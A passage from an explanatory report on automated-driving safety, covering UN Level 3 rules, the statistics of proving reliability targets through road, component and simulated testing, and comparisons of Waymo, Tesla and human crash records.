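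FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international federation of motoring clubs, raises a further objection, arguing that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Under Regulation 157, the system is still driving throughout the ten seconds, so by this argument a maker should not blame the user for a crash in that time.

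### What the products show

Although the limit is 130 km/h, BMW's system drove at no more than 60 km/h, and both BMW and Mercedes-Benz have dropped Level 3 for now. BMW gave weak demand as its reason, so the withdrawals are some evidence that Level 3 in a narrow domain is not useful enough to sell, but not that it was unsafe.

But low demand and caution about safety are connected. A traffic-jam system needs only modest sensors and can stop in its lane, but it works for only a small part of most journeys. A system for free-flowing motorways would be worth more to its owner, but it needs long-range sensors, a backup for each critical part and a reliable way to reach the shoulder. A Level 4 motorway car would need much of the same equipment.

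Makers are trying again in China, where two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at the North China University of Technology, told 蔺's newspaper that he expects Level 3 to reach large-scale use by 2027. The new standard will require models sold after July 2027 to monitor the driver.

General Motors plans to introduce its "eyes-off" system in 2028 in the United States, where UN approval doesn't apply. The American regulator is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027. Unless the US government adopts the new UN text or writes its own rule, General Motors can decide how many seconds of warning its drivers get and where the car stops if they don't respond.

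## How a reliability target can be shown to be met

A maker has to show that its car meets a target such as one death in ten million hours before its customers have driven that many hours. The most direct evidence would be a long stretch of test driving in which nobody dies, but no maker can complete a long enough stretch before putting a car on sale.

### Three divided by the rate

A good test should rarely let a dangerous car through by luck. For 95% confidence, a car exactly at the limit of *r* deaths per mile must have only a 5% chance of driving the test distance *d* without a death. With the earlier formula for a constant failure rate, that means:

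e^(−*rd*) = 0.05, so *d* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r*, or about 3 ÷ *r*

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that this distance is 275 million miles for the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table applies the same formula to two of the targets in hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph and a test fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night.

| Limit | Driving needed without a death | Time for 100 cars |
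|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 10 years |
| One death per 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or 900 million miles | 34 years |
| One death per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles | 3,400 years |

American drivers cover 90 billion miles in about ten days, but no test fleet drives nearly that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries.

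For the strictest target, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a third of the distance in the table because they leave out the factor of three. A test of that length gives 63% confidence.

The confidence level is partly a matter of judgement. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that ISO 21448, the standard covering poor perception and judgement, sets no minimum and uses 67% in its example. At that level, the required distance falls to 1.1 ÷ *r*, but a car exactly at the limit passes one time in three.

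A test that allows no deaths also fails many cars that are safer than the limit. A car twice as safe as the limit has a 78% chance of at least one death over the 95% distance, and even a car ten times as safe has a 26% chance. The maker can't respond to a death by driving on until the average improves, because repeated chances let more unsafe cars pass by luck. A test that allows one death from the start needs a distance of 4.7 ÷ *r*, and one that allows two needs 6.3 ÷ *r*.

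The test miles also have to resemble the driving that customers will do. A maker could drive 900 million miles on empty motorways at noon and learn little about how its system handles roadworks in the rain.

### Small improvements and new software

Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse than some limit. Suppose a car is 20% safer than drivers were in 2013. Over 6.4 billion miles, those drivers would cause about 70 deaths and the car about 56. A count of 56 is just low enough to show with 95% confidence that the car is safer. But the count would be higher than that about half the time, so the maker would have only about a 50% chance of proving the improvement. Large differences are easier to detect, which is one practical argument for aiming well below the human death rate.

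Makers also change their software during the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a single changed line of planning code can introduce a new failure, so the count of test hours has to start again. A fleet of 100,000 Level 3 cars, each driving itself for an hour a day, would need ten months to complete 30 million hours, so it would never finish if monthly updates restarted the count.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign that follows a death during testing may also make the earlier data obsolete.

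Restarting the mile count after every software change seems too strict, since most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest one justification for counting miles driven with earlier versions. If a simple safety system, separate from the driving software, prevents most crashes, the overall crash rate may stay roughly constant when the driving software changes. However, new software can introduce new kinds of mistakes that the safety system was not designed to catch.

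Updates do not always fix the faults they target. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a Waymo update had stopped its driverless taxis from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a tester who counted only crashes would have missed the fault.

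### Testing the parts

Nobody can drive far enough to show that a car meets its reliability target, so makers test the car's parts separately and calculate how often the whole will fail. A draft technical standard suggests that Level 3 cars need only about as much road testing as current Level 2 cars, so most of the evidence for their stricter targets would have to come from sources other than road testing.

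Werling and colleagues describe how to show that a two-out-of-three vote among camera, lidar and radar meets a reliability target. Testers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and count how often each sensor fails to detect the person early enough for the car to stop. To avoid treating a sensor with no misses as perfect, they estimate its chance of a miss as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2).

| Sensor | Misses in 1,000 encounters | Estimated chance of a miss |
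|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *p*₁ = 1 in 1,002 |
| 2 | 1 | *p*₂ = 2 in 1,002 |
| 3 | 2 | *p*₃ = 3 in 1,002 |

The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term corrects for counting more than once the case in which all three sensors miss. The result is about 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters. A tester who only watched whether the car stopped would need roughly 100,000 faultless stops to reach the same estimate. Examining the sensors therefore cuts the number of encounters needed about a hundredfold.

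That figure is a best estimate, not a 95% confidence limit. If every sensor were as bad as its 95% limit allows, the vote would fail about 6 times in 100,000. Even so, the saving is large enough to make some otherwise impossible tests feasible.

BMW's illustrative case of the partly blocked lane, for instance, allows one failure in 2 million encounters, and the car meets such a lane once every 50 hours. Showing this by testing the whole car would take 6 million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours on the road. If the car instead follows the majority of three independent channels, each channel may miss one encounter in about 2,400. Showing that takes about 7,300 encounters per channel. All three can be tested on the same encounters, which would take about 370,000 hours of driving.

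Testers can also split a failure rate into how often a situation occurs and the chance of failing in it, and measure each by the cheapest method. For example, recordings of ordinary driving show how often lanes are blocked, and track tests show how often the car fails when they are. But the uncertainties add up, so if each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being too optimistic, the combined result may have up to a 5% chance.

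### When the sensors fail together

All of these reductions in testing depend on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, thick spray from a lorry hides the pedestrian from two of the three sensors at once. The vote then fails in about 11 encounters in 100,000, ten times as often as calculated. Yet there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters would include no such case, and the testers would then record the same misses and publish the same figure as if the sensors failed independently.

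Even a weak correlation between the sensors' errors makes the vote fail much more often. If each sensor misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000 and the correlation between any two is 0.01, the vote fails about six times as often as it would with independent sensors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes statistical models that allow for such correlations, but the models need the correlation's value as an input.

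The main weakness of testing by parts is that measuring shared causes of failure takes the data the method was supposed to save. To rule out a shared cause that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, testers need about 300,000 encounters without one, as many as a direct test of the whole car would take at the same confidence. Engineers can get around this only by using knowledge that doesn't come from counting encounters. For example, they know that darkness affects a camera but not a radar, and they can deliberately test in spray, snow and low sun instead of waiting for those conditions to occur.

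Anyone showing that a reliability target is met also has to consider parts that all the sensors share. A vote among three sensors doesn't help if the computer that counts the votes crashes or the brakes fail.

### Simulated miles

A simulator can run the car's software through more situations in a day than a test fleet meets in years. The UN's approach to approval combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, testers take situations from databases of real traffic, estimate how often each occurs and simulate the car in many variations of each. They then calculate the risk from each situation, much as BMW does for each hazard, and add up the results.

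The sum is only as accurate as the list of situations and the simulator. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how completely a database covers the operating domain, but there is no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage. Testers also have to assume that a car that handles gaps of 20 and 30 metres will handle one of 25, which isn't always true of software.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a simulator may perfectly predict how one version of the driving software performs and still fail for the next. If the new version occasionally makes the car move in an odd way that confuses human drivers, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes unless its simulated drivers get confused in the same way. The objection applies less to a traffic-jam system, which mostly follows the car in front, than to one that has to negotiate with other drivers.

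Developers commonly test new software by replaying recorded sensor data, which avoids the need to simulate cameras and radar. But a maker that moves a camera or switches to a sharper one needs new recordings, and the other cars in a recording can't react to what the new software does.

Near misses are another source of evidence, because they are far more common than crashes. Researchers fit a curve to the closest encounters in ordinary driving and extend it to estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero. In published tests, this method needed much less driving than counting crashes and gave results consistent with accident statistics. But the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers measure closeness.

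To study deaths directly, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of a human driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software makes.

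### Starting with a belief

Bayesian methods let a maker combine road tests with what it already believes about the car. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious version. The maker states only how confident it is, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. If the car falls short of that goal, the method assumes the case that is hardest to detect, a car only just worse than a human. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human, the number of miles without a death is:

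ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) ÷ *θ*) ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

Here *θ* is the initial confidence, *p* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and *ε* is a hundredth of that rate. The 10% and 90% rows match Zhao and colleagues' results, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
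| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, a maker that starts out 95% sure needs no road test, because it has already assumed the conclusion. The method is useful only if the initial confidence comes from strong evidence, such as a simple emergency brake that engineers have checked thoroughly, rather than from the maker's optimism.

A small change in software can change a car's behaviour a great deal, so experience with an earlier model may be poor evidence about a new one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore recommends initially assuming that all failure rates are equally likely, until there is a standard way to justify a different assumption. The required distance is then about 3 ÷ *r* again. The paper also compares ten ways of reducing road testing and concludes that none can fully replace it.

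### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to provide evidence about their safety. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers, counting crashes regardless of fault. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the number of crashes, treating the human rate as exact.

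| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The top row has a wide range because it reflects about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's count may rise, because the company leaves a crash out of this row until it has the police report.

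Waymo's comparison with human drivers avoids several of the mistakes that make other makers' figures hard to trust. It counts vehicles in crashes for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, uses human crashes from the same counties, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts the human rate for the third of these crashes that nobody reports to the police. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars.

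In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the human drivers' cars seems to matter little.

Empty cars are another possible source of bias, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. But airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

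The best independent check found a smaller but still large advantage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurers' institute IIHS, read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. With 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%, not counting errors in judging the reports.

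IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. An average over several cities may therefore be a poor predictor of results in a new city. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. These figures show no sign that cautious braking increased rear-end crashes overall, though it may have offset part of the benefit.

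None of this covers the roads where Level 3 cars drive. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless motorway trips nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. A fleet with an excellent record on city streets still had trouble with roadworks, where a Level 3 car most needs to warn its driver.

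### Tesla and Level 3 cars

Tesla's supervised system has a far longer record, more than 8.2 billion miles, but more miles won't make its comparison with unaided drivers fair. If drivers take over whenever the road gets difficult, the comparison is biased, and ten times as many miles would narrow the error range without reducing that bias.

Tesla's driverless taxis are even harder to assess, because nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

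The same gap exists for Level 3. IIHS describes cars with such systems as very rare, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz have withdrawn theirs, so the record will grow slowly. If 10,000 owners each used a traffic-jam system for two hours a week, they would accumulate about a million hours a year. At that pace, testing a target of one death per ten million hours would take 29 years. Waymo's results can't fill the gap, because its cars never hand control to someone who hasn't been watching the road.

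### What the records show about deaths

The table shows how many deaths average American drivers would cause over the same distance, at the 2025 rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles.

| Record | Miles | Expected deaths | Can it support a claim about deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 | 271 million | 3 | Not yet |
| Waymo, in the IIHS study | 50 million | 0.6 | No |
| Tesla, with a supervising driver | 8.2 billion | 90 | It has the miles, but Tesla publishes no separate count of deaths |
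| Tesla's European road tests | 793,000 | 0.01 | No |

Waymo is close to having enough miles to show whether its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than the average American vehicle. If they had been in none over 271 million miles, their rate would be below 1.1 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. The national average in 2024 was 1.69 per 100 million miles. A single fatal crash would raise Waymo's upper bound to 1.75, which is too high to show that its rate is below average. The company doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, and says it has too few miles for a statistical test. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for city streets.

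With so few events, the counting rules can decide the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting crashes regardless of fault could add this death to Waymo's total, even though another car hit him first.

For now, the serious-injury figures are the best substitute for data on deaths, and they make it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people on city streets. This assumes that serious injuries and deaths fall together, as they tend to with human drivers. Tesla could provide much stronger evidence about supervised driving by publishing data on deaths in crashes involving its cars, including the road type and how many seconds before impact the system was last on. None of the published records discussed here can support a claim about deaths in Level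 3 cars.

### Why disengagements mislead

Because crashes are rare, companies and journalists often compare test fleets by disengagements, which happen far more often. But disengagement counts don't measure the rate of unwarned failures.

Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles and report 100 disengagements. In the first, 99 are timely takeover requests, and in the other case a safety driver grabs the wheel to avoid a barrier. In the second, drivers have to prevent 50 crashes without warning. Both fleets average 10,000 miles between disengagements, but the second has 50 times as many unwarned failures.

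The count of disengagements also includes events that were not failures. A nervous safety driver may take over in a situation the car would have handled, where a relaxed driver would wait. A company can improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer or by choosing easier roads, neither of which makes the car safer. Zhao and colleagues call the use of disengagements as a safety measure potentially dangerous because it rewards companies for improving the figure.

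Miles per intervention, the version that owners of supervised cars like to quote, also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. If a car drifts towards the next lane while that lane is empty, the car and the driver may both fail to record it. The figure can improve without any change in the car, because drivers who come to trust the car intervene less.

A company can still use its disengagement records to forecast future disengagements and plan its next year of testing. Zhao and colleagues made such forecasts by fitting several models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's data, checking how well each had predicted later months and correcting its errors. These forecasts don't show how often the car would have crashed without its safety driver.

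### Counting unwarned failures directly

A maker can measure unwarned failures much sooner than deaths. In the worked case with 99% coverage, the limit is one unwarned failure per 120,000 hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 360,000 hours of driving without an unwarned failure, or about a year for 100 test cars that each drive ten hours a day. Testing the death rate directly would take 30 million hours.

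A car that meets a situation it cannot handle once every 1,200 hours would meet about 300 of them in those 360,000 hours. If it gave the driver a timely request to take over in all 300, the maker could also claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence.

The shorter test relies on the assumption that one unwarned failure in a hundred kills somebody. If the true share is one in ten, the test has to be ten times longer. The maker therefore needs crash data or simulations to estimate how deadly each kind of failure is, and should record at least the following for every hour of driving:

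- the road type, speed, weather and software version, including for hours in which nothing happened
- when each hazard first became visible, when the car reacted and when it issued a request
- what the car would have done if the safety driver had not stepped in, according to a simulation of the next few seconds
- any crash during the request or in the 30 seconds after the handover, whoever was steering

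Testers also have to look for failures that neither the car nor the driver noticed. They can fit extra sensors that the driving software doesn't use, or check a random sample of recordings by hand. If they find only half of the failures that happened without a warning, the true rate of these failures is twice what they report.

Evidence of how ordinary owners respond has to come from customers. A maker could start by selling 1,000 cars. If each drove itself for an hour a day, together they would cover 365,000 hours in a year, as much as the test fleet. If the car were ten times as deadly as the limit allows, those 1,000 cars would cause about one death every three years, whereas a fleet of 100,000 would cause about 36 a year. Unwarned failures would be roughly a hundred times as common as deaths, so the maker should use them to decide when to sell more cars.
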